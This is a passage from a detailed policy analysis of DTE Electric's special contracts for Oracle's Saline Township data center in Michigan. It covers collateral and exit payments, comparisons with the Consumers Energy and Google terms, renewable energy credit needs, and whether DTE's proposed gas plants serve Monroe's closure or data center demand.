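Under that Commission order, the default collateral is a letter of credit or cash. The default amount is half the exit fee, according to the National Law Review. Half of Saline's largest termination payment would be about $1.1 billion.

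The Commission declined to make a parent guaranty a default option because the tariff would cover future customers whose credit was unknown. It warned that an industry-wide decline could also hurt previously healthy parent companies. But it would allow a guaranty in individual cases if the utility showed that accepting one was "reasonable and prudent" given the customer's risk and credit rating.

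The environmental groups argue that the Commission then ignored its own test. They say DTE Electric did not try to show that a guaranty was reasonable for this customer, and that neither of the Commission's Saline orders contains the required analysis. Their appeal calls the change "capricious", which Michigan courts have defined partly as "apt to change suddenly". It also cites federal decisions that require an agency to give good reasons for changing a policy.

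The Commission answered in its March 2026 rehearing order that it had "thoroughly addressed the differences" between the two cases in December. According to the groups, the Commission explained in the pages it cited that the Consumers case was contested, acknowledged that the Saline terms do not match the November order in every respect, and told DTE Electric to propose a tariff that does. The groups say it did not explain there why a guaranty was enough for Saline.

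The groups have a good point about the missing explanation, which the Commission could have given in a few paragraphs, but the two outcomes may be consistent. Oracle was a known company with a published credit rating, so the Commission's main reason for rejecting guaranties in the Consumers case did not fully apply. The Saline contracts also tie the letter of credit to the parent's rating, which partly accounts for risk.

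### Oracle's credit and debt

The environmental groups told the Commission in December 2025 that two major credit rating agencies, Moody's and S&P, had a negative outlook on Oracle, which means they may lower its rating. The groups blamed Oracle's rapidly growing debt. They repeated the warning in their August 2026 brief, calling the company's finances "notably weak".

At the end of 2025, Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt. S&P rated it BBB and Moody's rated it Baa2, both two steps above speculative grade, or junk. These figures may have changed by late 2026.

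Those ratings don't justify "notably weak", because a company rated BBB is unlikely to default in any given year. But the Saline contracts run until 2045, which is a long time to rely on one company's credit. A slump in AI could also empty the campus and damage Oracle's finances at the same time, making its guaranty least reliable when it matters most.

### Whether DTE could absorb the loss

The Commission has cautioned that DTE Electric, not its customers, would have to bear the loss if the collateral fell short. The caution covers the remaining exposure under both contracts "minus the value to customers", which could reduce the utility's share. For example, DTE Electric might argue that the batteries it kept had value to customers and that customers should therefore pay something for them. The Commission did not explain how it would measure that value.

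DTE Energy, the parent company, had operating earnings of $1.53 billion in 2025, according to Planet Detroit (2026). That figure includes its gas utility and other businesses. The $460 million cost of the substation and transmission upgrades is about 30% of those earnings.

A default soon after DTE Electric had built or hired all the batteries would be more serious. Fifteen years of battery charges at $239 million a year would have a present value of about $2.2 billion, discounted at 7%. Including the substation and transmission upgrades, the exposure would be almost $2.7 billion, or about 21 months of earnings. If DTE Electric recovered half the value of the batteries by selling their services in the market, the loss would be closer to one year's earnings.

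DTE could probably survive a loss of that size, but its customers might still be affected. A weaker credit rating would raise DTE Electric's borrowing costs, which customers normally pay through their rates. A future Commission might also feel pressure to let the utility recover some of the loss so it could keep investing in the grid.

In January 2026, the Michigan Attorney General (2026) expressed concern about using DTE as a "backstop" instead of requiring enough collateral from the customer. The concern is reasonable even though DTE is a large company. Without a letter of credit, the loss would fall on the company that customers depend on for power rather than on a bank outside Michigan's electricity system.

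### How the terms compare with those for other data centers

Consumers Energy's terms are now part of its published rates. They apply to new loads of at least 100 MW, including groups of smaller sites under one owner. The Commission has ordered DTE Electric to propose its own tariff that follows the November findings. DTE Electric also has special contracts with Google for its campus in Van Buren Township.

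| Term | Saline contracts | Consumers Energy tariff | DTE Electric's large-customer tariff | Google contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bill | 80% of contracted capacity | 80% | To follow the Consumers findings | 80% |
| Length | To February 2045, about 17 years at full load | At least 15 years, with up to 5 years to reach full load | To follow the Consumers findings | 20 years |
| Exit payment | Months left until ten years after full load, or 24 months if greater; less in the last two years | Minimum charges for the months left in the contract, as the utility proposed | To follow the Consumers findings | 15-year payment guarantee |
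| Collateral | Parent guaranty, plus a letter of credit if the parent's rating requires it | Letter of credit or cash; guaranty only in individual cases | To follow the Consumers findings | Unclear; the attorney general wants stronger backstops |

The minimum bill is the same in all the terms that are known. The exit payments differ more. Consumers Energy proposed a 15-year term after the period of growth, with an exit fee covering every month that remained. Applied to Saline's minimum bill, its formula would give:

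| Years after full load | Saline termination payment | Payment under the Consumers formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10 | $460 million | $1.1 billion |
| 13 | $460 million | $460 million |

The Saline terms are therefore weaker for most of the first thirteen years. After that, the Consumers payment would be lower than Saline's if the customer had given notice to leave. But a Consumers contract renews for five years unless the customer gives four years' notice, whereas the Saline contract ends unless Green Chile Ventures asks to extend it.

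Laura Connolly, a Consumers Energy director, testified that a long term was needed because contracts to buy power generally last 15 to 25 years and the utility may take 30 years to pay off its own plants. Even the Consumers tariff could therefore expire before customers had fully paid for those contracts and plants.

Saline's terms are stricter in at least two ways. Green Chile Ventures cannot reduce its contracted capacity, while Consumers Energy proposed allowing each data center one reduction. Green Chile Ventures has a separate obligation to pay for up to 1,383 MW of batteries, which greatly increases the cost of leaving early.

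Attorney General Dana Nessel was also dissatisfied with the Consumers tariff and asked for a rehearing in December 2025. Consumers Energy (2025) said in a news release that her challenge would undo new protections for customers.

### The dispute over Google's contracts

Allnutt reported that the Google contracts include a 15-year payment guarantee, compared with about ten years for Saline. At the same price and the same 80% minimum, the guaranteed payments per megawatt would total about 50% more under the Google contracts.

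Nessel still considers the terms too weak. She mainly objects that the Commission let DTE Electric compare costs and benefits over the whole 20-year term instead of year by year. According to her office's statement in The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts* (2026), the Commission accepts that other customers will subsidize the campus from 2035 to 2038. She argues that customers would struggle to challenge those costs until the contract ended, and that the later benefits might never arrive.

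This makes Nessel's earlier concern about Saline more plausible. She had warned that the words "aggregate revenues" in DTE Electric's acceptance letter could permit a subsidy in some years, but the Commission denied that the wording weakened its condition. If the Commission has now accepted four years of losses in the Google case, it might also accept a temporary loss at Saline, where DTE Electric expects the yearly benefit to shrink after 2029.

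Comparing totals over a whole contract is riskier when the customer can leave early. Other customers may pay more in the middle years and expect to get the money back later. If the data center leaves before then, they could lose money unless the termination payment is large enough to cover the shortfall.

### Which rules bind the Saline campus

The Saline campus is subject to its two special contracts, to Rate D11 and to the Commission's conditions. The Consumers tariff does not apply because Consumers Energy is a different utility, and the Google contracts bind only DTE Electric and its customer under those contracts. The Commission has said that DTE Electric's new large-customer tariff will not apply to Saline.

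The new large-customer tariff could still apply to the campus later. Green Chile Ventures could switch to it, but not before December 2031 if full load arrives on schedule. The company would have little reason to switch if the terms were stricter. If it wants to stay beyond February 2045, DTE Electric will decide which rate schedule to offer and could choose the new tariff.

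## Whether the campus will require new gas and renewable power plants

The campus will increase the amount of renewable energy DTE Electric needs, because state law bases each utility's requirement on its sales. Whether the campus also creates a need for gas plants is disputed. In September 2026 DTE Electric asked the Commission to approve two gas plants, which it says will replace a retiring coal plant. Environmental groups say the new plants will mainly serve data centers.

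### How much energy the campus will use

The campus would use 12.1 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously at 1,383 MW. Kevin Bilyeu, who directs renewable energy planning at DTE Electric, forecast 10.9 terawatt-hours in his October 2025 testimony. That is 90% of the maximum, although a footnote in the testimony gives 88.5%.

Bilyeu expected the campus to use 5.0 terawatt-hours in 2027 and the full 10.9 every year from 2028 to 2045. DTE Electric's other power supply customers would use about 39.9 terawatt-hours in 2028, so the campus would take a little over a fifth of the total. To generate 10.9 terawatt-hours in a year, a 1,400 MW gas plant would have to run at an average of 89% of its maximum output.

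### What Michigan's 2023 law requires

Public Act 235 of 2023 requires a utility to get renewable energy equal to a set share of its retail sales and to prove it with renewable energy credits. The utility generally gets one credit for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it generates or buys, and it can save a credit for up to five years. It can also buy credits without the electricity, but only for up to 5% of what it needs.

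At 10.9 terawatt-hours a year, the campus adds this much to DTE Electric's requirement:

| Period | Required share of sales | Extra credits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2029 | 15% | 1.6 million |
| 2030 to 2034 | 50% | 5.5 million |
| 2035 onward | 60% | 6.5 million |

The campus would raise the utility's total requirement by about a third in the early 2030s. The increase would be smaller if Green Chile Ventures joined a voluntary green pricing program, in which customers pay extra for renewable power, because the law excludes those sales from the calculation. Bilyeu assumed the company would not join.

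Michigan also has a clean energy standard, which reaches 100% in 2040, according to The Gander Newsroom. Nuclear power counts toward it, and so does gas if the plant captures at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

### Why DTE Electric's estimates range from 443 MW to 3,247 MW

The upper estimate assumes that DTE Electric builds enough new solar to supply 60% of the campus's energy. Solar panels produce nothing at night and less in winter, so Bilyeu assumed that they would average 23% of their maximum output:

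10,903,572 megawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours × 60% ÷ 23% ≈ 3,247 MW

Using the campus's full 1,383 MW and a 25% average for solar gives nearly the same answer, about 3,320 MW, because the higher energy use and higher solar output almost cancel out. Wind turbines run more of the time, so by Bilyeu's figures 2,800 MW of an even wind and solar mix would be enough.

The lower estimate counts credits from plants that DTE Electric had already planned to build. The utility expected to save up credits before the requirement jumps to 50% in 2030. With the campus, and no plants beyond those in its earlier plan, its balance would be:

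| End of year | Credits saved, or shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 14.7 million |
| 2030 | 7.9 million |
| 2032 | 0.06 million |
| 2033 | 1.5 million short |
| 2036 | 3.8 million short |
| 2038 | 2.7 million |

DTE Electric would therefore be short of credits for only about five years, after which the plants already in its plan would supply enough. Bilyeu estimated that another 443 MW of wind and solar by 2032 would cover the shortfall. The arithmetic supports his estimate, since at an average of 27% of their maximum output, those plants would earn about a million credits a year, or more than 4 million from 2033 to 2036.

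But 443 MW understates how much renewable energy the campus will use. By the end of 2032, the campus would have used about 18.7 million credits that DTE Electric could otherwise have saved. Other customers will pay for most of the plants that produce those credits. Without the campus, DTE Electric might have sold some of the surplus or built more slowly.

The low estimate also depends on construction staying on schedule. DTE planned for its own plants to produce almost four times as many credits in 2032 as in 2026. If the growth planned from 2028 onward came a year late, the saved credits would run out in 2031 instead of 2033. DTE agreed in 2023 to aim for 600 MW of new renewable projects a year from 2026 to 2028, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Commission approves settlement agreement on DTE Electric Co integrated resource plan* (2023). Utility Dive reported that DTE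 put 330 MW of solar into service in 2025 and had another 745 MW under development.

DTE Electric's benefit model uses about 1,800 MW of solar, a convenient assumption rather than a forecast. Neal Foley reached it by averaging two figures that measure different things. The higher figure is the solar needed to supply the campus's share from scratch, and the lower, 443 MW, is what DTE Electric must add to an existing plan. The average also treats the 443 MW as all solar, although Bilyeu described a mix of wind and solar.

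### Who pays for the renewable plants

DTE Electric will recover the cost through the power supply surcharge, so Green Chile Ventures will pay about 21% of it at full load and other customers will pay the rest. Green Chile Ventures will also pay the same share of the cost of DTE Electric's existing renewable plants.

The table shows what the solar capacity in each estimate might cost. It uses the same guesses as before: solar costs $1.5 million per megawatt, first-year costs are the same share of investment as for the substation, and power is worth $30 per megawatt-hour.

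| New solar | Investment | First-year cost, less the value of the power | Other customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 443 MW | $0.7 billion | $51 million | $40 million |
| 1,800 MW | $2.7 billion | $206 million | $163 million |
| 3,247 MW | $4.9 billion | $372 million | $294 million |

In the first year, the cost to other customers would be about $130 million higher under the upper estimate than under DTE Electric's assumption, and about $120 million lower under the lower estimate. Both differences are large compared with the yearly benefit, which DTE Electric expects to peak at almost $300 million. Most of the cost would come in the 2030s, which may help explain why the utility expects the benefit to decline after 2029.

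The clean energy standard could add to these costs. In 2040, the 60% renewable requirement would cover 6.5 of the campus's 10.9 terawatt-hours. The other 4.4 terawatt-hours, the yearly output of a 500 MW plant running nonstop, would have to come from more renewables, nuclear power or gas with carbon capture. Foley lists the renewable requirement among the items included in the benefit estimate, but does not list the clean energy standard.

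### What will supply the campus before new plants open

The proposed gas plants would open at the end of 2031 and 2032, four to five years after the campus is due to reach full load. Until then, its energy will have to come from existing plants, new wind and solar farms, and the wholesale market.

DTE Electric will also lose coal power in those years. The 2023 settlement requires it to close two of the four units at its Monroe coal plant by the end of 2028 and the other two by the end of 2032. Foley testified that the company does not plan to delay those dates to serve the campus.

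If Monroe runs at half its maximum output on average, closing the first two units will remove about 6.7 terawatt-hours a year. DTE Electric's earlier plan would add about 6 terawatt-hours of renewable energy between 2026 and 2029. The new renewables would roughly replace the lost coal power, and most of the campus's 10.9 terawatt-hours would still have to come from elsewhere.

Charlotte Jameson, chief policy officer of the Michigan Environmental Council, expects some of the campus's electricity to come from existing gas plants. She told Planet Detroit that DTE might run its Belle River plant more. DTE has been converting Belle River from a 1,270 MW coal plant that ran most of the time to a gas plant meant to run when demand is high. DTE did not directly answer Planet Detroit's question about whether such plants would run more often.

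Jameson's concern is reasonable, at least until about 2030. DTE told investors in 2025 that it had enough spare capacity to serve the campus without building new generation, according to RTO Insider's *DTE Energy Lands 1.4-GW Hyperscaler Agreement* (2025). But a plant with spare capacity burns more fuel when it serves a new customer, so the campus could cause a large increase in gas use without requiring a new gas plant.

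### The September 2026 plan

DTE Electric filed its new integrated resource plan on 24 September 2026. It would raise the utility's capacity from 16 to 33 gigawatts by 2046, according to Allnutt's *How data centers factor into DTE’s 20-year power plan* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *DTE Names Sites, Costs for 2 Gas Plants* (2026) gives these details of the main changes in gas and coal:

| Plant | Capacity | Cost | Date |
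|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plant, Handy Township, Livingston County | 1,400 MW | $3.9 billion | Opens by end of 2031 |
| New gas plant, Milan Township, Monroe County | 700 MW | $2.5 billion | Opens by end of 2032 |
| Monroe coal plant | 3,066 MW | Not applicable | Closes in 2028 and 2032 |

To reach 33 gigawatts after closing Monroe, DTE Electric would have to add about 20 gigawatts, only a tenth of it from the two gas plants. DTE Energy's *Building the Energy Grid of the Future* lists renewables, storage, nuclear power and programs to manage customers' electricity use among the other additions. Doubling capacity would not double the energy supply, because solar farms produce much less energy per megawatt than gas or nuclear plants do.

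The gas plants would have only seven or eight years before the clean energy standard reaches 100%. DTE says carbon capture will help it meet the state's climate goals. Canary Media's *A Michigan utility’s iffy plan to trap CO2* questions that plan. It is unclear whether the $6.4 billion total for the two plants includes capture equipment.

Consumers Energy, another Michigan utility, filed its plan three weeks before DTE and also wants to build two new gas plants, along with a larger amount of wind, solar and storage, according to Michigan Public's *Consumers Energy says it will nearly double electricity production* (2026).

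### Whether Monroe or data centers explain the gas plants

Environmental groups say DTE needs the 2.1 gigawatts of gas mainly to serve 2.4 gigawatts of data center demand. The Saline campus accounts for 1.4 gigawatts of that demand and Google's campus for 1.0. DTE says the main reason is the loss of 3 gigawatts at Monroe, Allnutt reported.

DTE has sometimes cited plant retirements and customer demand together as reasons for new power plants. In April 2026, DTE spokesperson Ryan Lowry said the company was considering gas with carbon capture and nuclear power to help replace Monroe and serve new data centers. When DTE announced in August that it would seek approval for the gas plants, it cited both retiring plants and changing customer demand, according to Allnutt (2026).

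Comparing the plants DTE Electric needs with and without the Saline campus would be the most direct test. The Commission ordered the utility to include that comparison in its plan, but DTE Energy's public summary does not give the results or mention data centers. Public figures allow a rough test, which gives different answers for capacity and energy.

On capacity, DTE has the better case. Monroe's closure removes 3,066 MW. The two gas plants would provide 2,100 MW, and the 780 MW of batteries in the 2023 settlement would provide about 750 MW of summer capacity credit. Together they would not quite replace Monroe, so they would leave nothing over for data centers. Green Chile Ventures is paying for batteries that should meet nearly all of the Saline campus's own capacity requirement. (This compares the rated power of the coal and gas plants, and MISO would count somewhat less than that for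 both.)

The energy figures support the environmental groups' position. The table shows estimates of how much more energy DTE Electric would need from other sources in 2035 than in 2026. The estimates include the renewable plants in the utility's earlier plan and assume that Monroe runs at half its maximum and Google's campus at 90%.

| Change from 2026 to 2035 | Terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
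| Growth in other customers' use | +1.8 |
| Monroe's lost output | +13.4 |
| Renewable plants in the earlier plan | −18.0 |
| **Need without the two data centers** | **−2.8** |
| Saline campus | +10.9 |
| Google campus | +7.9 |
| **Need with both data centers** | **+16.0** |

The planned renewables would more than replace Monroe's energy if the data centers were not built. With the data centers, DTE Electric would need another 16 terawatt-hours. The two gas plants would produce about 13 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at an average of 70% of their maximum output.

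These totals are approximate. If Monroe runs at 60% instead of 50%, the need without data centers would be about zero. Converting Belle River removes some more coal power, and the new plan may include more renewables than the old one. Yearly totals also don't show when power is available. Solar farms could produce enough energy over a year and still leave DTE Electric short during a cold, dark week in January, when a four-hour battery would not help much. This is a good reason to have some plants that can run for days.

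Monroe's closure can therefore explain why DTE Electric needs about 2 gigawatts of dependable capacity, but not why it would run the gas plants most of the time. Jameson has argued that batteries and renewables could replace Monroe. That would be easier without the data centers, because DTE Electric could keep a few gas plants for emergencies and get most of its energy from wind and solar.

### How much of the gas is for Saline

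In October 2025, DTE Energy chief executive Joi Harris said the Saline campus would not require more fossil fuel generation, but that each additional 1-gigawatt data center might require a new gas plant. DTE's plans since then partly fit her statement. When she made it, DTE expected to add 1.5 gigawatts of gas generation by 2032, including a plant to replace its Monroe plant, according to Utility Dive. DTE signed the Google contract in 2026, and by September of that year it wanted 2.1 gigawatts of gas generation.

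This sequence suggests that some of the extra 0.6 gigawatts is for Google's campus or for demand expected from later customers. The Saline campus may still need gas, because DTE had already agreed to serve it when it gave the 1.5-gigawatt figure.

Harris's distinction also depends on the order in which the customers signed up. If Saline takes DTE Electric's spare generation, the utility can't also use it to replace Monroe or serve Google. The Saline campus would use about 58% of the two campuses' combined energy, so it would be odd to attribute all the new gas generation to Google just because Oracle signed first.

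Judging by the public figures, the Saline campus probably adds little to the need for gas capacity if DTE Electric builds the batteries on time, but it greatly increases the need for energy. Gas plants could supply much of that energy, or DTE Electric could build more wind and solar. Jameson made a similar point in November 2025, when she called for "real growth in renewable energy" to prevent a rush to build gas plants, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel, Michigan Environmental Council hold roundtable* (2025).

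### Why the cause matters for other customers

DTE Electric's estimate of the affordability benefit does not appear to include any gas plants. Foley's list of the costs that the campus adds does not include any gas plants.

If the first-year cost of the gas plants were in the same proportion to investment as the substation's, it would be about $750 million. Suppose the campus paid 18% of that, its estimated share of DTE Electric's total costs. The effect on other customers would then depend on how much of the $6.4 billion DTE Electric would have spent without the campus:

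- If it would have built both plants anyway, the campus would save other customers about $135 million a year by sharing the cost.
- If it would have spent 18% less, other customers would break even.
- If it would have spent half as much, other customers would pay about $240 million more.

These figures leave out the fuel and market purchases that the new plants would replace, so the actual loss in the last case would be smaller. But they show why DTE's explanation is convenient for its affordability claim, because if Monroe is the reason for the plants, the campus helps pay for plants that customers needed anyway.

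Green Chile Ventures could leave without a termination payment in February 2045, when the gas plants would be only 12 or 13 years old. If the contract ended then, other customers would have to pay what was still owed on the plants, unless new customers needed the power.

### When the Commission will decide, and what its decision will settle

State law generally gives the Commission 300 days to decide on an integrated resource plan or recommend changes, and 360 days in total. A decision should come between late July and mid-September 2027, counting from 24 September 2026. The Saline campus should be drawing power by then but may not have reached full load.

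DTE Electric is also seeking certificates of necessity for the two gas plants, as it told the Commission in August (Marcellus Drilling News, *DTE Asks Michigan for 2 Gas Plants*, 2026). A certificate establishes that a plant is needed and that the utility can recover its approved cost through customers' bills. Once the Commission issues a certificate, opponents will find it much harder to argue in a rate case that DTE Electric should not have built the plant.

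Outside parties will have better access to the evidence than they did when the Commission approved the Saline contracts. Parties to these cases can sign nondisclosure agreements to see confidential material. According to a May 2026 Michigan Public Service Commission order, the Commission adopted new filing rules on the day it approved the contracts, and under those rules a utility should justify any claim that information is confidential. Nessel or the environmental groups could use the case to test the comparison with and without the campus, including its assumptions about Google and other new customers.

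Bilyeu had expected to file an amended renewable energy plan in 2027, after the integrated resource plan, but the Michigan Public Service Commission told DTE Electric to file the two together. Filing them together would let the parties check whether the utility now expects to need closer to 443 MW or 3,247 MW for the campus.

The Commission will leave the question of how to divide the cost of the plants among customers to later rate cases. If it rejects the gas plants, DTE Electric would still have to supply Green Chile Ventures with up to 1,383 MW for the campus until 2045, and would have to find the energy elsewhere. The utility could propose more wind, solar and storage, buy more power from the market, or ask to keep part of Monroe open past 2032.
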